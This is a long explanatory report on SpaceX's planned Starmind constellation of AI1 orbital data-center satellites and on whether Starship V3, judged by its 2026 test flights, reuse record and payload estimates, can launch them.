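# Starship V3 as the launch vehicle for SpaceX's AI1 satellites

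## What SpaceX plans to launch

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to build Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites that would run artificial intelligence (AI) software in orbit. SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and showed the design of the first Starmind model, AI1, on June 8, 2026. Each AI1 would carry about as much computing hardware as one server rack, a tall cabinet of computers. Large data centers hold thousands of these racks. SpaceX intends to launch the satellites on Starship V3, the third version of its largest rocket, which first flew in May 2026.

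SpaceX called the project the "SpaceX Orbital Data Center system" when it applied for a license in January 2026. It later chose the name Starmind, for which it had filed a trademark, and Musk confirmed the choice in June, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX names its AI Orbital Data Center satellite constellation*.

### Why put a data center in orbit

An orbital data center does the same job as one on the ground. A user sends a request, AI chips process it, and an answer comes back. In SpaceX's design, the answer travels by laser from the AI satellite to Starlink, the company's existing constellation of internet satellites, which sends it down to Earth.

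A large AI data center draws as much power as a city, and developers can wait years for a grid connection. SpaceX argues on *Starmind*, the project's web page, that orbit is the fastest way to add computing capacity because power on Earth is getting harder to find. A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way. It also needs no land or local planning approval.

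Cooling in space is less of an advantage than SpaceX suggests. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which a data center on the ground releases into air or water. Space is cold, but a vacuum insulates well, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, which requires large radiator panels. SpaceX points out that this eliminates chillers, fans and cooling towers, and says it cuts the power used for cooling by a factor of about ten. That may well be right, but the saving is in electricity, and a rocket still has to lift the mass of the radiators and solar panels.

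Other companies are also pursuing orbital data centers. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites a list of nine companies, five of them American, kept by the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space.

### The orbits and the license

SpaceX designed AI1 for low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface. At the planned altitude of about 600 km, a satellite circles the Earth in a little over an hour and a half. In most orbits at that height, it would spend up to a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels would generate no power. This would remove much of the advantage of being in orbit.

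SpaceX plans to put its AI1 satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit, which keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At 600 km, the plane of an orbit tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, which passes nearly over the poles, turns by just under one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around the Sun. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) places AI1 in a dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time. A satellite in this orbit follows the line between day and night with its panels in sunlight.

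SpaceX advertises "continuous" solar power in a dawn-dusk orbit, which is a slight exaggeration at 600 km. For roughly three months around one of the solstices, a satellite there still passes through the Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit. A rocket also carries less to a near-polar orbit like this one than to an eastward orbit, because it doesn't get the extra speed that the Earth's rotation gives an eastward launch.

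On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied for a license to operate the constellation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates satellites' use of radio. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a request for up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. Some would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted only 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would pass through Earth's shadow on nearly every lap, so the argument from near-constant sunlight does not apply to them. Lasers would carry most of the traffic, and SpaceX would use radio to control the satellites and as a backup.

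SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines, which require a licensee to deploy half of its constellation within six years and all of it within nine. The deadlines are meant to stop companies from holding unused radio frequencies that others could use. In *Waiver Requests* (2026), an attachment to the application, SpaceX argued that it could not hoard frequencies because it would use radio only as a backup and would claim no protection from interference.

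On November 25, 2026 the FCC said yes to the million satellites and set a looser timetable in place of the usual one. Smith gives the dates:

- one satellite by November 25, 2033
- 10 percent of the constellation by November 25, 2035
- half by November 25, 2038
- the rest by November 25, 2040

That works out to twelve years for the first half and fourteen for the whole. The FCC allowed six combinations of altitude and inclination (the orbit's tilt relative to the equator). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the permitted altitude range as 500 to 1,002 km, about a third of the span SpaceX had asked for.

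FCC approval is therefore weak evidence of how quickly SpaceX will launch the satellites. SpaceX could launch only one satellite in the next seven years and still meet the first deadline. It could also leave half a million satellites for the final two years. One million is the maximum, and the FCC did not have to judge whether any rocket could launch that many.

The FCC did not weigh the project's effects on the environment or astronomy, which it ruled were outside its jurisdiction. The Secure World Foundation had asked for a technical review of the environmental impact of more launches and of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision because of the satellites' effect on the night sky.

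### The AI1 satellite

Musk presented AI1 in a 30-minute video on X with SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl. The video came out three days before SpaceX priced its initial public offering, and TechSpot (2026) called it as much a pitch to investors as a technical roadmap. Musk showed a rendering with a list of specifications, as Bloomberg reported in *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). The numbers that follow are therefore design targets that nobody has measured on a working satellite in orbit.

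With its solar panels open, AI1 would span 70 meters, more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8, and stand 20 meters tall. According to Quartz, the panels would produce 150 kilowatts in total, at 250 watts per square meter. That implies about 600 square meters of panel. Pumps would move liquid coolant from the chips through up to 110 square meters of radiator. The cooling system would have spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, grains of dust that hit spacecraft at several kilometers a second.

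Musk and Dahl both described AI1 as simpler than a Starlink satellite. It needs solar cells, a radiator and laser links, much of which SpaceX already makes for Starlink, and it doesn't need the complicated antennas that Starlink uses to serve customers on the ground. Omitting those antennas does simplify the design, but AI1 also has to keep a rack of data center chips running, which a Starlink satellite does not. Nvidia, the chip designer supplying SpaceX for the first satellites, is more guarded. In the August announcement of their work together, NVIDIA (2026) listed power, heat, bandwidth, reliability and physical integration as constraints that differ "dramatically" from those on the ground.

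### Counting computers in kilowatts

SpaceX describes AI1's computing capacity in terms of electrical power, 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The AI industry now sizes its data centers the same way. Chips change every year or so, so a chip count soon means little, whereas power determines how big a grid connection a site needs or, in orbit, how much solar panel area. But newer chips do more work per watt, so two data centers with equal power can do very different amounts of computing.

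A kilowatt is a thousand watts, roughly what an electric kettle draws at a low setting. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. Musk compared AI1 with a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws around 140 kilowatts. For a sense of the larger unit, SpaceX's data centers on the ground stood at 1.4 gigawatts in a quarterly report cited in The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Matching that figure in orbit would take more than 11,000 AI1 satellites at 120 kilowatts each. (The comparison is rough. AI1's rating covers the computers alone, and figures for data centers on the ground often include cooling and other overhead.)

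A satellite can sustain its average power day and night but can reach its peak power only in bursts. Dividing a gigawatt by the peak therefore underestimates how many satellites and launches the plan needs for a steady gigawatt of computing.

On July 16, five weeks after the video, Musk wrote on X that AI1 would average about 160 kilowatts and peak at about 250, a wider gap than in the June figures, with batteries helping to supply the peak. The source used here for the post is Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), from the news blog of a shop that sells Tesla accessories, which is a weak source for such an important number. SpaceX's Starmind page gives the June figures. Musk's explanation is coherent, though. Chips that answer users' requests around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak draw, and the higher peak would let AI1 host a Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newer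 rack with 72 of its Rubin processors. Nvidia has since confirmed that it and SpaceX will base the first satellite on an adapted version of that rack, but did not say how much power it will draw.

| | June 8 design | July 16 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing power | 120 kW | about 160 kW |
| Peak computing power | 150 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries |
| Comparable Nvidia rack | GB300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
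| Radiator | up to 110 square meters | no new figure |
| Power per tonne of satellite | about 70 kW | no new figure |

The last row, power per tonne (or specific power), matters most for the launch because it links the computing that SpaceX wants in orbit to the mass that its rocket has to carry. SpaceX has published no mass for AI1, but 70 kilowatts per tonne implies a satellite of around two tonnes. This estimate is uncertain because SpaceX does not say whether it divided the average or the peak power by the mass. It also writes "ton", which could mean the American ton of 907 kilograms but probably means the metric tonne, since SpaceX gives its rockets' payloads in metric tons elsewhere.

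Musk did not give a new mass with his July figures, but the satellite's design seems to have changed. Panels that produce 150 kilowatts cannot power computers that average 160, even with batteries, which only store energy for later use. AI1 must therefore have larger or better panels. Its radiator must also shed a third more heat. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a radiator of the same size would have to run about 7 percent hotter in absolute terms, or about 25 °C hotter if it started near 50 °C. SpaceX could accept the higher temperature or fit a bigger radiator. Batteries that can cover a 250-kilowatt peak also add mass. SpaceX may have saved mass elsewhere, but it has not said so, and the June figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne may no longer describe the satellite it plans to build.

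SpaceX calls Starship's full reusability and payload capacity "critical" for putting satellites this large and heavy into orbit. SpaceX's current rockets, Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, are much smaller and lose their upper stage on every flight. Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes to low Earth orbit and Falcon Heavy about 64, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale.

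## How Starship V3 works and how its flights have gone

SpaceX designed both of Starship's stages to return. The first stage, Super Heavy (the booster), lifts the rocket for about two and a half minutes and returns to the launch site a few minutes later. The second stage, which SpaceX calls Ship, carries the satellites to orbit and can return after about a day. To land, each stage hovers beside the launch tower while two mechanical arms on the tower close around it. This maneuver, known as a tower catch, replaces landing legs.

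SpaceX launched Starship V3 four times between May and November 2026. All four Ships released their payloads and survived reentry, and the tower's arms caught the fourth. SpaceX has not yet recovered a V3 booster. A year earlier, most people would have expected it to recover a booster before a Ship, since the booster has the easier trip home and SpaceX had already caught three older ones.

### One mission, step by step

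Flight 15 left Starbase, SpaceX's launch site on the Texas coast, on November 13, 2026. It was the first flight on which SpaceX tried to bring both stages back to the tower, so it is the best example of how a routine mission would go. Most of the times below come from *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026).

At liftoff the rocket stands 124 meters tall and weighs more than 5,000 tonnes, nearly all of it liquid methane and liquid oxygen. The booster's 33 Raptor engines together produce more than 18 million pounds of thrust, roughly one and a half times the rocket's weight. Starship can lose an engine during ascent and still complete its mission. Reuse is more demanding, because the engines have to restart minutes later and then fly again without a rebuild. The launch pad also has to survive liftoff, because the booster returns to it. On Flight 6, in November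 2024, the liftoff damaged the tower, so SpaceX had to divert the booster to the sea.

About two and a half minutes after launch, the booster shuts down most of its engines, and Ship lights its six engines while the stages are still attached. This is called hot staging, and it saves propellant because the rocket keeps accelerating during separation instead of coasting. But Ship's exhaust blasts the top of the booster, and a reusable booster has to withstand that on every flight.

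The booster then flips around and relights its engines for the boostback burn, which cancels its speed away from Texas and sends it back toward the coast. It falls tail first, steering with grid fins, which are lattice panels near its top that work like small wings. Just before it reaches the tower, it fires 13 engines to brake, then drops to five and finally three, so that it almost hovers between the arms. SpaceX used an older booster on Flight 11 in October 2025 to test this landing burn, which was "planned to be used on the next generation Super Heavy" (Spaceflight Now, *Starship • Flight 11*).

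The booster's return takes less than seven minutes and leaves little margin. The booster has to save enough propellant for both burns, and it cannot use that propellant to lift satellites. Most of its engines have to restart for the boostback burn, and 13 have to light again for the landing. It also has to arrive very close to the right spot at the tower, because a miss could wreck the pad.

Ship's first burn ends a little more than eight minutes after launch. On Flight 15, a second burn of about 20 seconds put Ship in orbit at an altitude of 275 km, 26 minutes into the flight. Ship also had two fallback options, according to SpaceX's flight plan, quoted in *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026). It could have stopped short of orbit on a path that would bring it down safely without another burn, or left orbit early over one of several chosen stretches of ocean.

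Next, a slot-shaped door opens in Ship's side, and a dispenser pushes the flat satellites out one after another. SpaceX planned to release 26 Starlink satellites in 42 minutes on Flight 15, or one about every 100 seconds. Ship can't release any satellites unless the door opens. Flight 9, in May 2025, released none of its eight dummy satellites. The door also has to close properly for Ship to fly again, because an opening in the hull is dangerous during reentry.

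The Starlink satellites climb the rest of the way with their own thrusters. AI1's planned altitude of about 600 km is more than twice that of either of Starship's orbital flights, so SpaceX will have to fly Ship higher or have the AI1 satellites make a similar climb.

Ship then waits in orbit for about a day until its track passes over Texas again, because the Earth turns about 22 degrees during each 90-minute orbit and every pass crosses the ground farther west than the last. Ship has to keep its landing propellant cold and its electronics running throughout. Then it turns tail first and fires an engine to slow down, which is the deorbit burn. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that Flight 15 did this with a single engine after more than 20 hours in space.

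If that engine fails to light, Ship stays in orbit until air drag pulls it down, and SpaceX can't control where it lands. Much of it could reach the ground because it is about 50 meters long, made of steel, and has a heat shield. This is the main reason SpaceX kept Starship's first 13 flights just short of orbit, on paths that ended in the ocean whether or not the engines restarted.

Ship hits the upper atmosphere at nearly 8 kilometers a second. It comes in belly first so that the air slows it as much as possible, and the air in front of it turns into plasma (gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons). Thousands of ceramic tiles cover the belly and keep the heat away from the steel. Ship can survive reentry after losing some tiles, and several have, but one that has to fly again soon needs nearly all of them in place and undamaged, or SpaceX will spend the time between flights replacing them.

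For Flight 15, SpaceX put extra fasteners on the tiles most likely to fall off during launch and closed gaps where plasma could get behind them. It also covered a large part of the belly with curved tiles, which reduce heating in the joints. According to David's account of the plan, three of the 26 satellites carried cameras to photograph the heat shield after release, which let engineers see the tiles before deciding whether to bring Ship home.

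That decision matters more for Ship than for the booster, because the booster comes back from the sea while Ship travels east around the Earth and approaches Texas over land. SpaceX said it would attempt the return only if the flight control team had confirmed that the systems needed for reentry, the landing burn and the approach to the tower were healthy. Otherwise Ship would come down in the ocean.

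In the final minutes, Ship falls horizontally, steering with four flaps. It crosses the coast, turns around above the Gulf of Mexico and heads back toward the tower. Three engines then light and swing it upright, and it descends into the tower's arms. Flight 15's Ship arrived at about 3:20 p.m. local time on November 14, after a flight of 22 and a half hours. SpaceX planned to use one tower for both catches, so if the booster had also returned, the company would have had less than a day to move it out of the way.

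Catching a stage saves the weight of landing legs and leaves the stage beside the pad it will launch from next. Wall (2026) reports in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that SpaceX plans to catch both stages on every operational mission so it can inspect, repair and relaunch them quickly.

### What SpaceX changed in V3

V3 is only about a meter taller than V2, but SpaceX redesigned most of what is inside. The company designed it to carry about 100 tonnes, roughly three times as much as V2.

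The engines are a large part of that. Raptor 3 produces about 250 tonnes of thrust at sea level, compared with 230 for Raptor 2, and weighs about 100 kilograms less. SpaceX built much of the plumbing and wiring into the body of the engine, so each engine no longer needs a separate heat shield. The booster's 33 Raptor 3s give it about 10 percent more thrust than before, and its tanks hold about 3,650 tonnes of propellant, a few hundred tonnes more.

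SpaceX made several changes to the booster for reuse. V3 has three grid fins instead of four, each about 50 percent larger. They sit lower, farther from Ship's exhaust, and now include the points where the tower's arms catch the booster. The ring between the stages, which lets exhaust escape during hot staging, now stays attached. Earlier boosters dropped it into the sea on the way back, so every launch needed a new one. V3 also relights all 33 engines for the boostback burn, where older boosters used 13. The burn is shorter and more forceful as a result, but 20 more engines have to restart in flight.

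(The version numbers can be confusing. SpaceX counts the boosters it caught in 2024 and 2025 as V1, although two of them flew underneath V2 Ships. For those boosters' successors, V3 was therefore a bigger jump than the number suggests.)

Ship also gained docking ports so that one Ship can refill another in orbit. NASA needs refilling for its Moon landings because a Ship reaches orbit with its tanks nearly empty. SpaceX plans to try a first transfer between two Ships in early 2027. The AI1 plan doesn't depend on refilling, since a single launch can take the satellites to low Earth orbit. That makes Starmind easier for Starship than the Moon landings, at least per flight.

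### The four V3 flights of 2026

| Flight | Launch date | Destination | Payload released | Booster | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | Just short of orbit | 20 dummy satellites, 2 modified Starlinks | Hit the Gulf at high speed | Soft splashdown, Indian Ocean |
| 13 | July 24 | Just short of orbit | 20 Starlink V3 | Hit the Gulf at high speed | Soft splashdown, Indian Ocean |
| 14 | September 28 | Orbit, about 275 km | 26 Starlink V3 | Controlled splashdown in the Gulf | Controlled splashdown, Pacific |
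| 15 | November 13 | Orbit, about 275 km | 26 Starlink V3 | Diverted offshore and lost | Caught by the tower |

Flight 12 was the first launch of V3 and the first from Starbase's second pad. One booster engine and one of Ship's engines failed on the way up, but Ship still reached its planned path, released its payload and made a soft splashdown. SpaceX skipped a planned test of restarting an engine in space. Only 20 of the booster's 33 engines relit for the boostback burn, which stopped after a few seconds, and only one lit for the landing.

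The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, classed the loss of the booster as a mishap. Nobody reported injuries or property damage, according to Quartz (2026), but the FAA said it would oversee SpaceX's investigation and would have to approve the final report, including any fixes. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported on May 27 that SpaceX could not launch Starship again until the FAA gave that approval. The FAA closed the case in time for a launch attempt on July 16, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026), so the investigation took about seven weeks at most.

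That attempt ended on the pad when some of the booster's engines did not start as planned and the computers shut down the rest as they were igniting. Musk said SpaceX would replace two engines before trying again, Scientific American reported. The rocket was intact, and Flight 13 launched eight days later.

Flight 13 carried the first Starlink V3 satellites, the model SpaceX designed for Starship. They burned up soon afterward, as planned, because the flight stopped short of orbit. This time the boostback burn worked. The booster came down on target, but Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) called the splashdown "hard". Only 10 of the 13 engines lit for the landing burn, and five of those then failed. Cameron and Kovac (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, described a spectacular explosion as the booster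 hit the water. Ship splashed down gently and, for the first time, survived tipping over into the sea, which gave SpaceX close-up pictures of its tiles, flaps and engine bay after a reentry.

Starship reached orbit for the first time on Flight 14. One of Ship's engines shut down early during the ascent, but the others carried it to orbit, where it released 26 working satellites. SpaceX had planned six orbits but ended the flight after just under two, bringing Ship down in the Pacific about three hours after launch. Several booster engines shut down during the descent, but the booster still made a controlled splashdown, the first for a V3.

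The first booster failed at the boostback burn, the second failed at the landing burn, and the third completed both but had engine trouble. That progress made it reasonable to try for a catch on Flight 15, although SpaceX was relying on one good splashdown.

Ship's part of Flight 15 went almost exactly to plan. It reached orbit and released all 26 satellites, and the tower caught it on the first attempt. This was the harder of the two catches SpaceX had planned for the flight, because Ship returns from much higher and at much greater speed than the booster.

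These last two flights were also useful satellite launches. SpaceX says that 26 Starlink V3 satellites add about as much internet capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches carrying the previous model. SpaceX can keep testing recovery on flights like these, because if a catch fails, it loses a stage but the satellites are already on their way. It learned to land Falcon 9 boosters the same way a decade ago.

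### What happened to the Flight 15 booster

Reports differ on how the Flight 15 booster was lost. Dinner, writing from Starbase on the day, described a "controlled splashdown" about six and a half minutes after launch. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, wrote that people at Starbase saw a "fiery plunge" offshore, and quoted a SpaceX commentator who felt the rumble. A day later, Malik (2026), in *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch*, reported that the booster exploded a few feet above the water when its flight termination system, a set of explosives that destroys a rocket in an emergency, went off.

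These accounts are mostly consistent. The booster steered to an offshore landing zone, as SpaceX had programmed it to if a catch looked unsafe, and exploded at or just above the surface. It is unclear whether the termination system or the impact caused the explosion. Malik's account is the most specific, but it is the reporter's description, not a quotation from SpaceX. Huot called the event a "contingency landing offshore".

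This makes little difference for reuse, since a booster that comes down in the sea is lost either way. The cause matters more, and SpaceX has given two explanations that sound different. About seven hours into the flight, Huot said SpaceX had initially been "go" for a catch, but late in the coast back to Texas the booster detected a problem with guidance, navigation and control and automatically aborted the catch. SpaceX later said the boostback burn had ended early because of low fuel mass, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). EconoTimes is not a strong source for rocket engineering, but Wall also mentions a low-fuel alarm.

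Both explanations most likely describe one chain of events. One of the 33 engines was out for the boostback burn. The burn stopped early when propellant ran low, leaving the booster off course, short of propellant for landing, or both. The guidance software would then have diverted the booster to the sea because it could not reach the tower safely. In that case the guidance system worked correctly, and the fault lies in whatever left the booster short of propellant. It might have burned too much on the way up, leaked, or had a bad sensor. SpaceX was still investigating the root cause as of November 15.

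The FAA does not appear to have commented publicly on the loss. It may not need to order an investigation like the one in May. FAA rules let a company list certain kinds of damage in advance as accepted risks of a test, and a loss on that list does not count as a mishap. It is unclear whether Flight 15 had such an exception. SpaceX plans to launch again in mid-December, which suggests it does not expect a long delay.

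### How much reuse SpaceX has shown

With V3, SpaceX has so far:

- reached orbit on two flights out of two that aimed for it
- released 52 Starlink satellites there
- restarted an engine after most of a day in space and brought a Ship back to the launch site
- caught that Ship with the tower

It has not yet:

- recovered a V3 booster
- recovered both stages from the same launch
- flown any Ship a second time, of any version
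- relaunched either stage quickly

The record with older boosters is better, though less impressive than it first sounds. SpaceX caught V1 boosters on Flight 5 in October 2024, Flight 7 in January 2025 and Flight 8 in March 2025, and later flew two of the three again. In a summary quoted by David, the company counts both as "successful reflights".

Booster 14 flew on Flight 7 and again 131 days later on Flight 9, with 29 previously flown engines. On Flight 9 it worked on the way up but broke apart on the way down, before its planned splashdown. Booster 15 flew on Flight 8 and again 221 days later on Flight 11, reusing 24 of its 33 engines, and made a controlled splashdown. Both reflights were successful if the test is whether a used booster can launch a Ship. But neither booster returned to the tower a second time, so SpaceX has never flown a Starship stage three times. The gaps of four and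 seven months also include design changes and waits for new Ships, so they are probably a poor measure of how fast SpaceX could turn a booster around if that were the goal.

It is hard to judge how much of this carries over to V3. SpaceX knows how to guide a booster to the tower, and the tower's arms work. But V3 has new engines and fins, and it restarts far more engines in flight. Most of the trouble has come from these restarts. On Flights 12 and 13, engines that had worked during the ascent either failed to relight or shut down on the way back.

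Ship is further from reuse than the booster. SpaceX has caught a Ship in its only attempt, which shows that the method can work but gives almost no evidence of how often it will fail or whether the caught Ship is fit to fly again. The heat shield is the biggest unknown, because no one outside SpaceX can tell from a video how many tiles need replacing. SpaceX first reflew a booster a little over seven months after first catching one. The same interval would put the first reflight of a Ship in mid-2027. That may be optimistic, since a booster returns more slowly and needs no tiles.

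Flight 16 will not test whether a Ship can be reused, because it will use a new one, Ship 43. It is not clear whether Ship 42, which the tower caught in November, will fly again. SpaceX fired all six of Ship 43's engines on the ground and released video of the test on December 6, according to Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*. The launch is due no earlier than December 16, which would be 33 days after Flight 15 and the shortest gap between two Starship flights. Flight 16 should follow much the same plan as Flight 15, giving SpaceX another chance to catch a V3 booster. SpaceX is also sending a booster to Florida, where it is building more launch pads.

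## How many AI1 satellites one Starship can carry

A Starship V3 that lifted its full 100 tonnes could carry 46 to 58 AI1 satellites, with a combined 5.5 to 7 megawatts of average computing power. The first launches will probably carry fewer. The most SpaceX has put into orbit on one Starship is about 52 tonnes, and AI1's orbit takes more energy to reach than the orbits Starship has flown to so far.

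### What one AI1 weighs

SpaceX has not published AI1's mass. The figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne implies a mass of 2.1 tonnes if it is based on the satellite's 150-kilowatt peak power, or 1.7 tonnes if on the 120-kilowatt average.

SpaceX doesn't make clear which of its two power figures the 70 kilowatts is based on. Its Starmind page calls the number "vehicle efficiency" and lists it just below both figures. Tom's Hardware calls it a density, also without specifying the power figure. It is probably based on the peak, because the solar panels also produce 150 kilowatts, and engineers usually compare a spacecraft's mass with the most its panels can supply. Using the peak is also more cautious, because it implies heavier satellites and therefore fewer per launch.

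Either mass would be hard to achieve. *SpaceX wants to launch 100,000 Starlink satellites to orbit* cites an FCC application in which SpaceX gives its next Starlink satellites a mass of 2 to 2.5 tonnes and an area of 300 to 400 square meters with their solar panels open. AI1 would have about 600 square meters of panel, up to 110 square meters of radiator and a rack of computers, yet weigh about the same or less. Omitting Starlink's large antennas saves some mass. But Nvidia's racks for use on the ground weigh well over a tonne, so SpaceX will have to remove much of the cabinet to leave enough mass for everything else.

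The radiator is another reason to doubt the low mass. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that the International Space Station sheds about 70 kilowatts of heat through 422 square meters of radiator. AI1 would shed up to twice as much heat from about a quarter of the area. A hotter radiator sheds far more heat, so this is physically possible, but the coolant would have to run much warmer than the station's. If the chips can't tolerate that, the radiator would have to be larger, which would make the satellite heavier.

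Musk's July revision probably makes AI1 heavier as well as more powerful. At 70 kilowatts per tonne, a satellite with a 250-kilowatt peak would weigh 3.6 tonnes. That estimate is probably too high because batteries supply part of the peak. Using the new 160-kilowatt average instead gives 2.3 tonnes. SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites* (2026) repeated the higher power figure in October, although its headline describes the satellites as part of Starlink. The June design is the only one for which SpaceX has given both power and power per tonne.

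SpaceX aims to fit more computing power into each ton of its later satellites. The S-1, its filing for the share sale, describes satellites "carrying over 100 kilowatts of compute power per metric ton." AI1 falls about 30 percent short of that, so the S-1's calculations of how much computing Starship can put in orbit assume a satellite that is lighter for the same computing power than the one SpaceX has shown.

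### Satellites and megawatts per launch

The table uses the June design. The lower end of each range assumes that AI1 weighs 2.1 tonnes, and the upper end assumes 1.7.

| Payload | Where the figure comes from | AI1 satellites | Average computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | Roughly the load on Flights 14 and 15 | 23 to 29 | 2.8 to 3.5 MW |
| 100 tonnes | SpaceX's design figure for V3 | 46 to 58 | 5.5 to 7.0 MW |
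| 200 tonnes | SpaceX's goal for later versions | 93 to 116 | 11.2 to 13.9 MW |

A full V3 load is equivalent to about 50 data center racks, enough for a few rows in one hall. If SpaceX reached the S-1's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, the same 100 tonnes would provide 10 megawatts.

These numbers are for a payload made up entirely of satellites. Ship also carries the dispenser that pushes them out, but SpaceX has not published the dispenser's mass or said whether it counts toward the 100 tonnes. If it does, every 5 tonnes of dispenser takes the place of two or three satellites.

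### What SpaceX has promised and what Starship has lifted

The 100-tonne figure is a design target. SpaceX says in the S-1 that V3 "is designed to deliver 100 metric tons to Earth's orbit" with both stages reusable. In the glossary, SpaceX defines payload capacity as a "theoretical" figure from computer simulations and warns that the real payload depends on factors such as the trajectory, the rocket's configuration and safety limits.

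Reusing both stages makes a 100-tonne payload harder to reach. Ship must carry its heat shield, flaps and landing propellant to orbit, and each tonne of these displaces a tonne of satellites. The booster's landing propellant reduces the payload by less per tonne because it travels only part of the way, but the booster needs far more of it.

SpaceX has missed its payload targets before. In a talk at Starbase in April 2024, Musk said that the Starship then flying could carry 40 to 50 tonnes, that V2 would carry more than 100 and that V3 would carry more than 200. V2's capacity turned out to be about 35 tonnes, and V3's target is now 100 tonnes. In the S-1, the 200-tonne figure applies to "future generations" of Starship.

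Neither V1 nor V2 delivered a payload to orbit. V1 never released a payload, while V2 released eight dummy satellites on each of Flights 10 and 11, on trajectories just short of orbit. If the dummies weighed about as much as the satellites they stood in for, each flight carried about 16 tonnes.

V3 has carried much heavier loads. TechSpot's *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space* (2026) gives the mass of a Starlink V3 as about 2 tonnes, so the 26 satellites on each of Flights 14 and 15 weighed about 52 tonnes in total. If each satellite had a mass of 2.5 tonnes, the top of the range in the FCC application, each load would have weighed 65 tonnes.

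Published Starlink masses aren't very reliable, though. The article on the 100,000 satellites gives the current model's mass as 800 kilograms and Falcon 9's usual load as 29 satellites, or 23 tonnes in total. According to the S-1, that is Falcon 9's limit when SpaceX recovers no part of the rocket. SpaceX normally recovers the booster on Starlink launches, which lowers the limit, so the satellites it flies now must weigh less than 800 kilograms.

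SpaceX's plan for Starlink V3 has a similar problem. The S-1 says one Starship will carry "up to 60" of the satellites, but at 2 tonnes each they would weigh 120 tonnes, more than Starship V3's design capacity. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026) gives both the 60 satellites and the limit of 100 tons. For both to be true, each satellite would have to weigh less than 1.7 tonnes, and Flights 14 and 15 would have carried only about 43 tonnes each. Alternatively, SpaceX may be counting on a later version of Starship, which would fit TechSpot's statement that the rocket can "eventually" carry 60.

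The best estimate of the payload on each of the two flights is therefore about 52 tonnes, with a plausible range of 43 to 65. That shows V3 can lift roughly half its design load, and it may be able to lift more. A light load makes sense on a test flight because it leaves a margin if something fails, as when Ship lost an engine on Flight 14.

Flight 15 is less reassuring because the booster ran low on propellant during its return, even though Ship was carrying only about half of V3's design load. A fault is a more likely cause than a basic shortage of capacity, but SpaceX has not yet lifted 52 tonnes and recovered both stages on the same flight.

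SpaceX is also changing how Starship flies so it can carry more. On Flight 13, the rocket met higher air pressure on the way up than on earlier flights, which put more stress on the heat shield tiles. SpaceX accepted this "in exchange for increased payload to orbit capability," according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). A rocket that accelerates sooner uses less propellant to counter gravity, but it also hits the thick lower air at a higher speed. If that pulls tiles off, Starship will carry more per flight but take longer to prepare for the next one.

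### Why a near-polar orbit reduces the payload

The Earth's rotation gives a rocket launched from Starbase an eastward speed of about 420 meters a second. A rocket heading for AI1's sun-synchronous orbit, which runs slightly west of north-south, has to cancel that speed, so its engines must provide about 500 meters a second more than they would for a launch due east.

That could take up a large share of Starship's payload capacity, even though it is small next to an orbital speed of nearly 8 kilometers a second. With Raptor engines, each extra 100 meters a second reduces the mass that reaches orbit by about 3 percent. That mass, perhaps 250 to 300 tonnes, includes the satellites, Ship and Ship's landing propellant. The last two are fixed, so the whole reduction, about 8 or 9 tonnes for each 100 meters a second, has to come out of the payload.

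By this rough estimate, a Starship that could lift 100 tonnes due east could lift about 60 tonnes to AI1's orbit. That is enough for 28 to 35 satellites, totaling 3.4 to 4.2 megawatts.

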